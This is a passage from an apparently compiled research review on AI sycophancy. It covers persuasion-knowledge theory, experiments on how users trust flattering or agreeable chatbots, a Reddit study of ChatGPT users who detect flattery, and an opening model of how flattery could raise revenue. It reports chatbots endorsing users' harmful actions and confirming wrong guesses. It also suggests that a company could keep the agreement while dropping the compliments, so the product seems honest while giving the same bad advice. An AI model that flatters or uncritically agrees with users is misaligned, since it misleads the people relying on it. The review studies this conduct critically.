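Campbell and Kirmani's two steps explain much of this. A five-second limit leaves little time to correct the first impression, and a busy customer has little attention to spare for it. After three days, people may have forgotten the reason to doubt the compliment. The kiosk shoppers answered the questionnaire after they had finished buying, when they could think about the clerk. It also included a question about flattery, which may have made them more suspicious if it came before the one about trust.

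The two steps fit less well with Main, Dahl and Darke's view that distrust of salespeople is partly automatic. If people distrust flattery automatically, the students who had five seconds to judge the store should have been suspicious too, but they thought it more sincere than the unhurried students did. Perhaps people automatically distrust clerks but not printed leaflets. Or the shoppers' distrust may not have been automatic. They reacted in much the same way regardless of when the compliment came, but they could have done so because they thought about it and decided that clerks always want something. Repeating the kiosk study with a five-second limit would help to settle this.

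It is also unclear how long suspicion lasts. Ray describes separate research by Darke and Robin Ritchie in which people who had seen a deceptive advertisement still distrusted other advertisements 24 hours later, including those from other companies. In the leaflet research, suspicion of the store seems to have lost much of its influence on choices within three days. Both results could be true, since suspicion could last a day and fade by the third. But people probably remember discovering a deception better than reading an overdone compliment, so the time they take to forget one is a poor guide to the other.

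### Predictions for private, repeated praise

None of these experiments tested a product that repeatedly praises its user in private, with nothing visibly for sale. But the results suggest how people would respond to one, and researchers could test each prediction.

When an AI product praises a user in private, no one else is there to doubt the praise. Strangers who later read the conversation should therefore find the product less sincere than the user did at the time. A more informative test would be to show users their own conversations again a week later, when nothing else needs their attention. Users who believed the praise because they were busy should become more skeptical, while those who believed it because they wanted to should change their minds much less.

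If Campbell and Kirmani are right, users should also be less suspicious of a product's flattery when no sale is visible. A company could test this by randomly showing users a compliment just before a request to renew their subscription, the same compliment weeks away from any request, or an equally friendly message without flattery. On Campbell and Kirmani's account, the compliment should arouse much more suspicion just before the request. Main, Dahl and Darke's results suggest that it would lower trust at either time if users think of the product as a kind of salesperson.

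The Persuasion Knowledge Model suggests that users who are praised repeatedly will lose trust suddenly. A user might accept compliments for months, then see that the product has praised a friend's hopeless plan in the same words. He would then have reason to doubt every compliment it has given him. Because users would lose trust at different times, their average trust could appear to decline slowly, and researchers would have to follow individuals to see the sudden drop.

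The coupon experiment suggests that users who recognize a product's praise as flattery should be more likely to choose it over an equally good product that doesn't flatter if they decide several days after last using it rather than immediately. The difference should be smaller among daily users.

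## Flattery from a computer

In the research described so far, the praise came from a person or a store's leaflet. Several experiments suggest that praise from a computer may persuade people more than a salesperson's would, even though the computer has no feelings about them. It earns no commission, so they may see no reason to suspect its praise. But people become suspicious when a machine seems too human, or when it compliments them and gives way to them at the same time.

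### Praise that people knew was empty

In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people work on a task with a computer that gave them feedback. One group got generic feedback, another got sincere praise, and the third got flattery that they knew did not depend on how well they had done.

Compared with the people who got generic feedback, the flattered participants still felt better, thought they had performed better, and had a higher opinion of both the interaction and the computer. They responded much as the sincerely praised group did.

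Readers of Chan and Sengupta's leaflet could discount the praise because the store wanted to sell them clothes. Participants in Fogg and Nass's experiment could discount the computer's praise because it contained no information about their work, but they had no particular reason to think that the computer's owner wanted something from them. The experiment is therefore evidence that people enjoy praise they know to be uninformative. It doesn't show how they would react if a company profited from their enjoyment.

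The experiment was also too small to compare flattery with sincere praise well. With about 14 people in each of its three groups, it could reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation, which is very large for psychology, so it could easily have missed a real advantage for sincere praise. The researchers concluded that flattery from computers can have the same general effects as flattery from people, but every participant dealt with a computer, and the comparison with human flatterers came from earlier research.

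Lee (2008) ran a similar experiment with a trivia game, in which players knew that the computer might give wrong answers. Some players received only factual feedback, while others also received praise for their performance. The results were consistent with the earlier ones.

Both experiments belong to a line of research that treats computers as social actors. It proposes that people apply the same habits to a machine that uses language as they do to each other, without deciding that it is a person. If habit were the whole explanation, flattery from a more humanlike machine should work better.

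### A flatterer with no apparent motive

In *The Persuasive Power of AI Ingratiation*, Usman, Kim and colleagues (2024) studied AI systems that ingratiate themselves with consumers and recommend products to them. Ingratiation made people more willing to accept the recommendations, but when the AI was humanlike, people were more likely to suspect an ulterior motive and became more resistant.

The researchers' explanation starts with self-enhancement. People who want to believe a compliment from an AI can tell themselves that it is especially accurate and objective. Suppose an app looks at photographs of a man's wardrobe, tells him that he has an excellent eye for color, and suggests a jacket. A shop assistant might say the same to any customer, but the app seems to have measured something, and he has little reason to ask how it did so.

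This result is closer to a sale than most of the evidence from Hong Kong, because participants responded to a product recommendation instead of only rating a store. However, accepting a recommendation is still easier than paying for the jacket.

In *Machine talk*, Chai, Li and Huang (2026) compared service robots with human staff in shops. Across five studies, people were more receptive to flattery from a robot but preferred praise from a human. They saw a human's flattery as selfish and a human's praise as generous, while a robot seemed to have neither motive. If that holds for chatbots, a company gains most by replacing its human staff with a machine when the compliments are undeserved.

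The two sets of experiments seem to conflict on humanlike design. Chai and colleagues found that a humanlike appearance did not change what people inferred about a robot's motives, but drawing attention to the robot's thought processes did, and it strengthened people's preference for praise over flattery. Both results could hold if people become suspicious when they think a machine has a mind that could want something, and a face isn't enough to make them think that. A text chatbot has no face, but it uses the first person and may describe how it reached its answer, so users could suspect it more readily than they would a shop robot.

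An AI companion would then risk losing the appearance of objectivity that makes a machine's compliments believable, because its maker sells it as someone to talk to, with a name and a personality. *CompanionSim* (2026) gives this some support. People rated simulated chatbots as less likable when the chatbots showed companionship behaviors (β = −0.08) and put less trust in their competence (β = −0.13). Claims about a relationship with the user lowered both ratings. But these effects are small, and people who go looking for a companion may enjoy behavior that others dislike.

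People also tend to see machines as disinterested when no compliment is involved. In four studies, *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) found that consumers rated products and services more favorably when an AI, rather than a person, was responsible for upholding moral rules, and that they suspected the AI of fewer ulterior motives. Enforcing a rule is very different from complimenting someone's taste, but the assumption that a machine has nothing to gain would make people more receptive to both.

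A chatbot gains nothing by flattering a user, but the company that sells it has a financial motive. A van dealer who compliments a customer also earns the commission on the sale, so a customer who wonders about the dealer's motive will find it. A chatbot user who looks for a motive may correctly conclude that the chatbot has none, without thinking about the company, which wants him to renew his subscription.

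People do seem to respond when the company's interest is obvious. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) cites research by Farmer and Harding, who found that explicit signs of a profit motive can reduce what people will pay for products an AI recommends, relative to products a human recommends. A compliment in a conversation about someone's marriage carries no such sign, so the motive is harder to see than in a shop, even if the company earns as much from it.

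### Compliments and changes of opinion

The experiments so far mostly treat flattery as a compliment that a machine either gives or doesn't. Chatbots can also please people by agreeing with them. Sun and Wang (2025) separated the two in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*. They recruited 250 American adults and analyzed the answers of the 224 who passed their quality checks. Each person spent about six minutes discussing driverless cars with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

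All four chatbots began with a neutral overview of the benefits and risks, then asked for the user's opinion. Two then took the user's side, telling skeptics only about the dangers and enthusiasts only about the benefits. The other two kept presenting both sides. Within each pair, one chatbot used compliments such as "That's an excellent point!" and the other kept a professional tone and avoided praise.

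Afterward, participants rated how much the chatbot had seemed artificial, insincere, or willing to pretend in order to please. The researchers reversed these ratings to get an authenticity score from 1 to 7.

| What the chatbot did | With compliments | In a neutral tone |
|---|---|---|
| Moved to the user's opinion | 3.55 | 4.09 |
| Kept presenting both sides | 4.03 | 3.71 |

The chatbot that complimented users and changed its position to agree with them seemed the least authentic. The one that changed its position without complimenting them seemed the most authentic, slightly more so than the one that complimented users but still presented both sides.

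Sun and Wang suggest that people accept one friendly signal at face value but start to suspect a strategy when they see two together, which fits the Persuasion Knowledge Model. Of the participants who met the chatbot that gave both signals, 26 commented that it was too agreeable, and one compared it to a "yes man". The researchers had also instructed the quiet version to agree with whatever the user said. A 26-year-old who met that version noticed that it agreed with him, but he did not believe it was programmed to and thought it was because "I was making good points".

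These results are weaker than they look. The interaction between compliments and agreement is statistically significant (p = 0.033) but accounts for only about 2% of the variation in authenticity. Sun and Wang describe the fall from 4.03 to 3.55 as significant, but their standard errors imply it would narrowly miss the usual threshold if tested alone. The rise from 3.71 to 4.09 would miss it by more. The experiment therefore provides better evidence that compliments change how people react to agreement than that agreement without compliments makes a chatbot seem more authentic.

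There is also a little doubt that the compliments were responsible. Participants rated the complimentary chatbots only slightly higher than the neutral ones on qualities such as being encouraging, warm and complimentary (4.97 against 4.81), although the researchers had tried to make the contrast obvious. The neutral chatbots were more formal too, so people may have been reacting partly to formality.

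Authenticity was not the only influence on trust. Compliments gave users a stronger sense of human contact, which averaged 4.10 with compliments and 3.56 without. Agreement made users less irritated and less inclined to look for flaws. The researchers estimate that each of these effects raised people's trust in the chatbot's competence and their intention to use it again. Combining compliments with agreement also harmed trust indirectly, by making the chatbot seem less authentic. A company that added compliments to an agreeable chatbot might therefore gain some trust by making it more sociable but lose some by making it less believable.

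Flattery had similarly mixed effects in a sales setting. In *When Flattery Backfires* (2026), 167 people received product recommendations from an AI agent that represented either a luxury brand or a mass-market one. A more flattering agent seemed warmer but less authentic, and both impressions were linked to what people thought of the brand and whether they intended to buy. Whether flattery helps the brand would then depend on which impression is stronger, and that could easily vary with whether a customer wants company or is just shopping.

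#### When users can check the answer

Agreeing with users is riskier for a chatbot when a question has a right answer than when it is a matter of opinion, such as driverless cars. In *Flattering to Deceive*, Carro (2024) asked people factual questions and gave one group a version of GPT designed to be sycophantic and another group standard ChatGPT. Everyone had to use their model at first and could then choose whether to continue. Those with the sycophantic model said they trusted it less, and their choices also showed less trust.

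If a chatbot accepts a user's mistaken booking forecast for a dog-grooming business, he can't look up the correct figure, and he may not discover the error until he has bought a van. Personal advice is often even harder to check, because no outcome settles whether a user was right to quarrel with his brother.

#### The commercial advantage of being subtle

These results suggest that the least noticeable form of sycophancy may be the most profitable. A reply that calls the grooming plan brilliant and accepts the forecast gives the user two reasons to be suspicious. If the reply accepts the forecast without praise and works out how many vans he will need, he may take it as competent help. If enough users complained about gushing, a company could remove the compliments but keep the agreement, which would make its product seem more honest while it gave the same bad advice.

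An earlier result counts against this. Rehani and colleagues had people rate chatbots designed to be either very sycophantic or not very sycophantic. Ratings of the two kinds differed by 2.17 standard deviations for uncritical agreement and 1.85 for obsequiousness. Both gaps are very large, and the one for agreement is if anything larger, so people can notice when a chatbot agrees uncritically.

But those people were reading conversations between a chatbot and somebody else, and the questions directed their attention to agreement. Sun and Wang's participants were judging a chatbot that agreed with them, and like the targets in Vonk's research, they may have been less suspicious than an observer would be. Rehani and colleagues also found that the gap in perceived agreement was smaller in personal conversations (1.53 points) than in moral ones (1.97), mainly because even the less sycophantic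 chatbot seemed fairly agreeable in personal ones. Users may therefore be worst at noticing agreement in personal conversations, the kind companions are made for.

There is less evidence that quiet agreement changes what people think. Among Sun and Wang's participants who started with a definite view, 72.9% of those with the quiet, agreeing chatbot kept or strengthened that view, compared with 57.1% of those with the neutral chatbot that gave both sides. But the average change was slightly smaller with the agreeing chatbot (0.40 against 0.45), and opinions did not shift significantly overall. A single conversation about cars is also poor evidence of how months of agreement about a person's own life would affect them.

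### What ChatGPT users notice

Some users notice flattery outside the laboratory, where no researcher points it out or asks them to rate it. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected discussions from r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum with 11.2 million members that is independent of OpenAI. They searched for 73 terms related to sycophancy and kept 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments from the second half of 2025, written by 54,014 people.

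#### How users catch it

The easiest sign of flattery to notice was the opening compliment. Users complained that replies began by calling their questions beautiful or excellent no matter how good they were, and one programmer said he wanted to scream at the chatbot to just answer.

Others ran their own small experiments. An entrepreneur who relied on ChatGPT for a startup deliberately gave it weak business ideas, and it supported them all. Some users pretended to be a different person, or asked the same question in another tone to see whether the answer changed. Some gave identical prompts to Claude or Gemini and got criticism where ChatGPT had given praise. One user noticed that the chatbot said he was right every time he objected, even though he knew he was sometimes wrong.

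In all of these tests, the user already knows what an honest answer would look like or has a second answer to compare with the first. In ordinary use, someone who sincerely asks whether his business plan is good has neither. He could get a comparison by submitting a plan he knows to be bad, but he would only think of trying this if he already suspected the chatbot.

#### What they do about it

Noshin and colleagues estimate that about 8% of the discussion concerned custom prompts or instructions to reduce sycophancy. Users told the chatbot to challenge faulty reasoning or to play a critical character. One recommended asking neutral questions. If a user says he felt ill after eating a banana and asks whether bananas are an allergen, the chatbot will lean toward allergy, but it will give a more balanced reply if he asks about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas. Another said that instructions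 worked better when they began with "Be" than with "You are". Users mostly judged what worked by whether the chatbot sounded less flattering, so they may have believed an instruction worked when it made the chatbot's tone sterner but did not stop it from agreeing with them.

Other users skipped the compliments and read the rest, and some moved to a competing chatbot. A few stopped using AI for anything emotional. The entrepreneur who tested ChatGPT with bad ideas appears in the paper twice more, once for changing its settings to get more criticism and again for switching to Grok and liking it better. For at least one customer, noticing the sycophancy was a step toward switching to a rival. These repeat appearances also show that a few talkative people can supply many of the examples in a study of this kind.

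Some users wanted the behavior to continue because they valued affirmation while dealing with trauma, isolation or a mental health crisis. One who worked in mental health defended GPT-4o for recognizing the progress a person had already made. Noshin and colleagues conclude that eliminating sycophancy entirely may be a mistake. But some of what these users describe is ordinary encouragement, which a chatbot could give without endorsing whatever they planned to do.

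#### How they explain it

Many users argued that OpenAI had made ChatGPT sycophantic to keep people engaged and attract subscribers. One compared the sycophancy with the features social networks use to hold attention. Another cited what he said were GPT-4o's hidden instructions, which told it to match the user's "vibe" and tone. Other users blamed training that rewards the answers people rate highly, or the human writing the model learned from. Some blamed users themselves for rewarding agreement.

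The people who saw a business decision had looked past the chatbot to the company and found an ulterior motive there, a step that the experiments suggest most consumers do not take. One of them had been convinced that a project would succeed, then came to believe that the people-pleasing was deliberate, lost all motivation and gave the project up. The Persuasion Knowledge Model predicts this kind of sudden loss of trust, although a single story can't show how common it is.

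The posts also can't show that the theory is correct, because most users have no access to a company's internal decisions. An instruction to match someone's tone shows that the company wanted conversations to feel natural, but it doesn't show that the company wanted unearned praise or expected to profit from it. The theory is useful here as evidence of what some customers believe, because that belief could affect whether they stay.

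#### What the posts leave out

People who write about flattery on a forum have already noticed it. Someone who believed that his plan was brilliant has no complaint to post. The posts therefore can't show what share of users detect sycophancy, and they probably make detection look more common than it is. They may also leave out some of the most dissatisfied customers, who have stopped using ChatGPT and no longer read a forum about it. Noshin and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit's users are younger, more Western and more comfortable with technology than the public.

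The percentages need particular caution. The researchers estimate that 9.46% of the discussion expressed negative feelings about sycophancy and 9.96% positive ones, but these figures don't show that Reddit users, let alone ChatGPT's customers, are evenly divided. The researchers counted words from lists, including a general list of emotional words, and a person can use a cheerful word in a sarcastic complaint. Their search terms also included "letter", "press" and "upset", which would bring in plenty of unrelated discussion.

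Posts are also self-reports, and users may be wrong about how flattery affects them. One user reported that his eyes now skip the compliments and go straight to the content. Chan and Sengupta's coupon experiment suggests that recognizing flattery may not be enough to cancel its effect. Skipping a compliment might weaken its effect more than reading and rejecting it, but nobody has compared the two.

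The workarounds also take effort, and only people who have noticed a problem will bother with them. A company could satisfy the customers most critical of flattery by offering a setting for blunt answers, and go on flattering everyone who doesn't turn it on.

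## Do users prefer and return to flattering AI?

Someone who finds a chatbot's compliments insincere may still use it again the next morning. Whether users return matters more to the company that sells the chatbot than whether they find the praise sincere.

People often say that users "prefer" flattering AI, but that can mean several things. Suppose a chatbot endorses the dog-grooming plan, along with its booking forecast. The user may then:

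- rate the reply highly;
- say that he intends to use the chatbot again;
- actually use it again;
- pay for a subscription.

Ratings, intentions to return, actual return and payment are each closer to revenue than the one before, and a company can lose a user at any point. A user might give a reply the top rating and stop using the app within days, or use the free version every day and never pay. Researchers have measured ratings and intentions many times, but they have much less evidence on whether people return and almost none on whether they pay.

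### How often AI takes the user's side

Much of this research concerns social sycophancy, which need not include a compliment. The best-known example is by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, which appeared in the journal Science in March. Myra Cheng, who also led the research on ELEPHANT, and her colleagues tested eleven models on three collections of text:

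- 3,027 requests for advice, each with an answer from a Reddit user or a professional columnist;
- 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and strangers judge who was at fault, all by writers whom the forum had judged to be in the wrong;
- 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work.

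When responding to requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action in 39% of cases and the models did so in about 87%. The models judged the writer not at fault in 51% of the forum posts and endorsed 47% of the harmful actions.

The paper summarizes this as AI affirming users' actions 49% more often than people did. That figure appears to be the average of three gaps of 48, 51 and 47 percentage points. A relative increase of 49% would be too low for the requests for advice, where the models endorsed users more than twice as often as people did. The other two gaps are based on the assumption that people would never endorse the user. This holds for the forum posts because the researchers picked writers whom the forum had condemned. For the harmful actions, the gap would be smaller than 47 points if people would have endorsed any of them.

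The rates also exclude replies that took no clear side. A typical model gave a clear verdict on only 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice, so the 87% covers less than a third of its answers. A preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), reports that models still endorsed users much more than people did under other counting methods. It also reports that the tests ran between March and August 2025. The models included GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and their makers have since released newer ones.

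### Being told you were right

The preprint reported a headline gap of 50% and two experiments with 1,604 people. The published version added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 people.

In two of the three experiments, participants imagined they had written one of four posts from the forum. Some read a reply that endorsed what they had done, while others read one that agreed with the forum that they were in the wrong. One experiment also varied whether the reply sounded like a friend or a machine. The other, which was new in the published version, varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written the reply.

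In the remaining experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified.

The table shows how much endorsement changed people's answers, in points on scales that run up to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined quarrel, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, author varied (801) | Own quarrel, live chat (800) |
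|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in its competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Every effect was smallest when people discussed their own quarrels, the most realistic case. Even then, people told they were right were about 13% more inclined to use the chatbot again and about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise make amends. In an exploratory analysis of the messages participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had been criticized apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had been told they were right.

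Participants trusted a reply less and rated it lower if they thought an AI had written it rather than a human, but endorsement swayed them about as much either way. Many described the endorsing chatbot as fair or objective, and Usman and colleagues think the same belief makes a machine's compliments persuasive. Endorsement also had a stronger effect on participants who thought the adviser more objective.

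A friendly tone did not make endorsement more effective. If anything, endorsement raised trust in the chatbot's integrity less when the reply sounded like a friend, but this result was barely significant. Sun and Wang found something similar when a chatbot both complimented people and agreed with them.

The main difficulty is that the comparison group was told they had behaved badly, so the difference in ratings combines pleasure at approval with annoyance at criticism. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as mild approval. But a company is unlikely to consider a chatbot that tells half its customers they behaved badly, so this comparison probably does not match the choice companies face.

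### A choice of three AIs

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did include a neutral option. They asked 500 American adults to describe a personal situation and discuss it briefly with three versions of GPT-4o. A sycophantic version affirmed the user's views, a neutral one offered several perspectives without taking a side, and a challenging one questioned the user's reasoning. Participants tried the versions in random order, knowing them only as Models A, B and C, and then picked the one they would most want to continue talking to.

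Most participants (54.6%) chose the sycophantic AI. The reported statistics imply that about 25% and 20% chose the other two.

People who picked the sycophantic AI tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were not significantly more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Those who picked the challenging AI were more likely to value its objectivity. Many users therefore seem to knowingly choose pleasant conversation over objective advice.

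People don't report this preference when researchers ask them in general terms. In a separate study of 228 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that participants considered sympathy and validation much more important from someone close to them than from an AI. A company that relied on such surveys could conclude that its customers want only information, then find in a product test that they choose the chatbot that comforts them.

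Participants could not choose an AI that was both warm and willing to disagree. The researchers made the neutral AI by having a second model remove any validating language from its replies, which may have removed some ordinary sympathy too. Some of the 54.6% might have preferred a warm AI that disagreed with them to the sycophantic one.

### When people like agreement less

Users' preferences seem to depend on what they want from the conversation. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on problem-solving tasks with a more sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one. They felt more engaged with the less sycophantic chatbot, thought they improved more with it, and gave it more credit for suggesting alternatives. One participant, however, considered it unreliable because it had contradicted their incorrect theory. Someone describing a family quarrel may have less reason to welcome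 correction than someone trying to finish a task.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), which found that current models were not sycophantic enough to polarize people's choices, also found that people slightly disliked a more sycophantic chatbot compared with the ordinary version. Participants said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a future task, and some of them got what they asked for. The ordinary version may already have been about as agreeable as they wanted, so the result is better evidence against adding sycophancy than against the amount that chatbots already have.

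Ratings from outside these experiments also show only a modest preference. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human choices between chatbot replies. The preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where the user deserved agreement. People may therefore favor agreeable replies because those replies are correct.

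### Enjoyable answers that mislead

Two sets of experiments, one on politics and one on a number puzzle, suggest that agreeable answers can make users more confident without making them better informed. Users' preference for agreement may therefore be harmful.

For *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) had 3,285 people discuss topics such as gun control and abortion with chatbots. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, some participants talked to a version of GPT-4o that affirmed their views, some to one that questioned them, and some to one with no special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs. Later experiments added more topics and models.

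*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that people preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones and chose to interact with them. They also considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and 4.04 points more certain, while disagreeable chatbots made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. These changes were small, and GPT-4o without special instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme.

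In the last experiment, Rathje and colleagues tested validation and facts separately. Some chatbots supported or opposed the user's position with facts, while others only validated or disagreed. Validation made people enjoy the conversation more, while one-sided facts made their attitudes more extreme. A company could therefore validate users and still give a balanced account of the evidence. Replacing compliments with quiet agreement would lose some of that enjoyment, even if it made the chatbot seem more authentic.

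#### The number puzzle

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, studied what happens when a chatbot selects evidence to fit the user's belief. In their study, 557 people saw the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and had to guess the rule behind the sequence. The rule was only that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, participants stated their guess, rated how likely it was to be right, and saw another sequence from the chatbot.

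Most people guess a rule that is too narrow, such as "numbers that go up by two". A chatbot that follows this guess might present 8, 10 and 12, which fits both the guess and the true rule. The player feels encouraged but has learned nothing. The sequence 2, 8 and 14 would have shown the player that the guess was wrong.

The players need not be vain for this to mislead them. Call a player's guess *h\**. If he assumes that the chatbot picks its examples independently of what he said, he can reasonably update his belief in any hypothesis *h* by Bayes' rule:

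*p*(*h* | *d*) ∝ *p*(*d* | *h*) × *p*(*h*)

But the chatbot has drawn the example *d* from *p*(*d* | *h\**), the distribution of examples he would expect if his guess *h\** were correct. Each example makes him more confident in *h\**, although the chatbot chose it only because he already believed *h\**. Batista and Griffiths prove that, averaged over players with different guesses, beliefs after such an exchange are the same as before it, so the group gets no closer to the truth.

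The results broadly matched the theory. When the chatbot presented random even numbers regardless of the guess, 29.5% of players found the rule, compared with 5.9% using ordinary GPT-5.1 and 8.4% using a version instructed to confirm their guesses. Players' confidence rose by 5.4 points out of 100 with the ordinary chatbot and fell by 56.8 points with the random sequences. But when a chatbot deliberately contradicted people's guesses, 14.1% found the rule, which was not significantly more than with the confirming version.

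Another version praised the players' thinking and tried to make them feel intelligent, but had no instructions about which numbers to show. Of the players who used it, 11.8% found the rule, about twice the rate with the ordinary chatbot. As in the political experiments, the damage evidently came mainly from the choice of evidence rather than from compliments.

Batista and Griffiths did not ask players which chatbot they liked, so their experiment can't show that people prefer the one that misleads them. The dropout rates are one hint that they might. Among players who saw random sequences, 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose chatbot confirmed their guesses. Some may have left because they were tired of being wrong.

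### After several weeks

Most of these experiments lasted minutes, and longer use could have different effects. Dana Calacci, who studies AI's social impact at Pennsylvania State University, has found that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people interact with a model, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*.

Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks. Some participants had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, and the rest had none. The conversations covered topics where validation could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

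Participants who used the sycophantic AI felt more understood by it than those who used the neutral one, and the difference grew over the three weeks. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to ask the AI for personal advice as friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their contact with other people, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group.

That is a small difference, and people with the sycophantic AI did not spend less time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues think that feeling understood so easily by an AI makes human company seem worse. If so, a sycophantic product could increase demand for itself by making human company less attractive, but three weeks was too short to show anyone replacing friends with it.

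The pleasure of a friendly AI can also wear off. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI every weekday for four weeks. They varied how strongly the AI sought a relationship with the user through behaviour such as joking, claiming feelings and showing interest in them. Relationship-seeking differs from flattery, but companion products often combine the two.

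At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the versions that avoided a relationship, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People never rated the relationship-seeking versions more helpful. These versions also left people sadder when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. Kirk and colleagues compare this pattern to habits in which people want something more while liking it less.

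First-day ratings may exaggerate how much people will enjoy a companion later. They may also be a poor guide to how many will stop using it, since people can be bored with an app and still miss it when it's gone. Moderately relationship-seeking versions were the most appealing, so a company that kept making its companion more relationship-seeking would eventually make it less appealing.

### Returning and paying

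The main studies measured different parts of the path from a good rating to a sale.

| Study | Rating | Intention or choice | Later use | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Quality and trust | Likelihood of using it again | No | No |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Helpfulness and feeling understood | Which AI to continue with | Only in paid sessions | No |
| Rathje and colleagues | Enjoyment and bias | Which chatbot to interact with | No | No |
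| Batista and Griffiths | No | No | No | No |
| Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial | Engaging, likeable and helpful | Intention to seek AI companionship | Only in paid sessions | No |

Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study comes closest to testing whether sycophancy makes people return. About 16% of participants in the AI groups did not complete all their sessions, and the rate did not differ significantly between the sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions. But the researchers paid a $10 bonus for finishing, which would have kept many people using an AI they disliked.

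People's behavior after the payments stop is more informative. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned some participants to use a companion chatbot and others to play word games. Sixty-five people from each group completed a follow-up. In the chatbot group, 14 reported having used the chatbot after the study ended, and 6 were still using it. In the word-game group, 40 had gone on playing after the study, and 26 were still playing. The study did not vary flattery, but it shows that a companion product can have trouble keeping people who did not seek it out.

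Some people find it very hard to stop talking to chatbots. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyzed real conversations of people whose chatbot use had become entangled with delusions, some of whom had sent tens of thousands of messages in a few months. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also tended to continue longer after the chatbot told users that they or their ideas had grand significance, which is close to flattery.

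These field data are valuable because they record what people did, but they can't show that flattery kept anyone talking. People who are already absorbed in a conversation may write the kind of messages that draw grand praise. The users were also an extreme group, and staying in a conversation is different from coming back the next month.

#### What people say they would pay

The best available evidence on paying for flattering AI comes from *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a separate project with the same lead researcher. In it, 530 people from 52 countries talked to four versions of a model side by side, without knowing which was which. Two versions had been trained further on people's ratings of earlier chatbots. An AI grader judged these two about half a point more sycophantic on a ten-point scale.

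Participants then stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each version, up to $10. They offered $0.43 and $0.33 more for the two versions with extra training than for the standard one. The bidding method gives people a reason to name their true price when they might have to pay it. Participants in this study did not have to pay, so the bids only show what they said they would pay.

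Most of the premium probably had little to do with sycophancy. The versions with extra training also gave longer and more specific answers, and specificity predicted high ratings about twice as strongly as sycophancy did. Each additional point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher out of 100, so a half-point increase would explain roughly one of the four to six points by which people preferred these versions to the standard one. If willingness to pay followed ratings, the extra sycophancy would be worth less than ten cents a week per user. This is a rough estimate based on a correlation, but even a few cents each would add up across hundreds of millions of users.

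Users' ratings may not predict their behavior. In 72% of cases, participants would pay most for the version they rated highest. But their stated preferences matched their behavior in the conversations, such as which version they wrote to first or most, only about 30% to 39% of the time.

None of these studies charged people for a subscription and tracked who renewed. The companies could do this much more easily, because they can run A/B tests on their own customers and already know who comes back and who pays.

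## How praise becomes revenue

Whether flattery is profitable depends on how much a company earns from a customer each month, how long they stay and how much their conversations cost to run. The same compliments can make money under one pricing plan and lose money under another.

### What a customer is worth

Suppose a company earns a margin of *m* dollars from a customer each month, after costs, and that each month's customers have a probability *r* of still being there the next month. The company earns *m* in the first month, an average of *rm* in the second, *r*²*m* in the third, and so on. The total is the customer's expected value:

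*V* = *m* / (1 − *r*)

The monthly margin on a customer, *m*, depends on how the company charges. Say a customer has *q* conversations a month and each costs the company *c* in computing. If he pays a flat monthly subscription of *p*, then *m* = *p* − *cq*. If he pays nothing and each conversation brings in *a* from advertisers, then *m* = (*a* − *c*)*q*.

The figures below are illustrative and don't come from any company's accounts. A subscription costs $20 a month, each conversation costs the company 10 cents, and advertisers pay it 15 cents per conversation.

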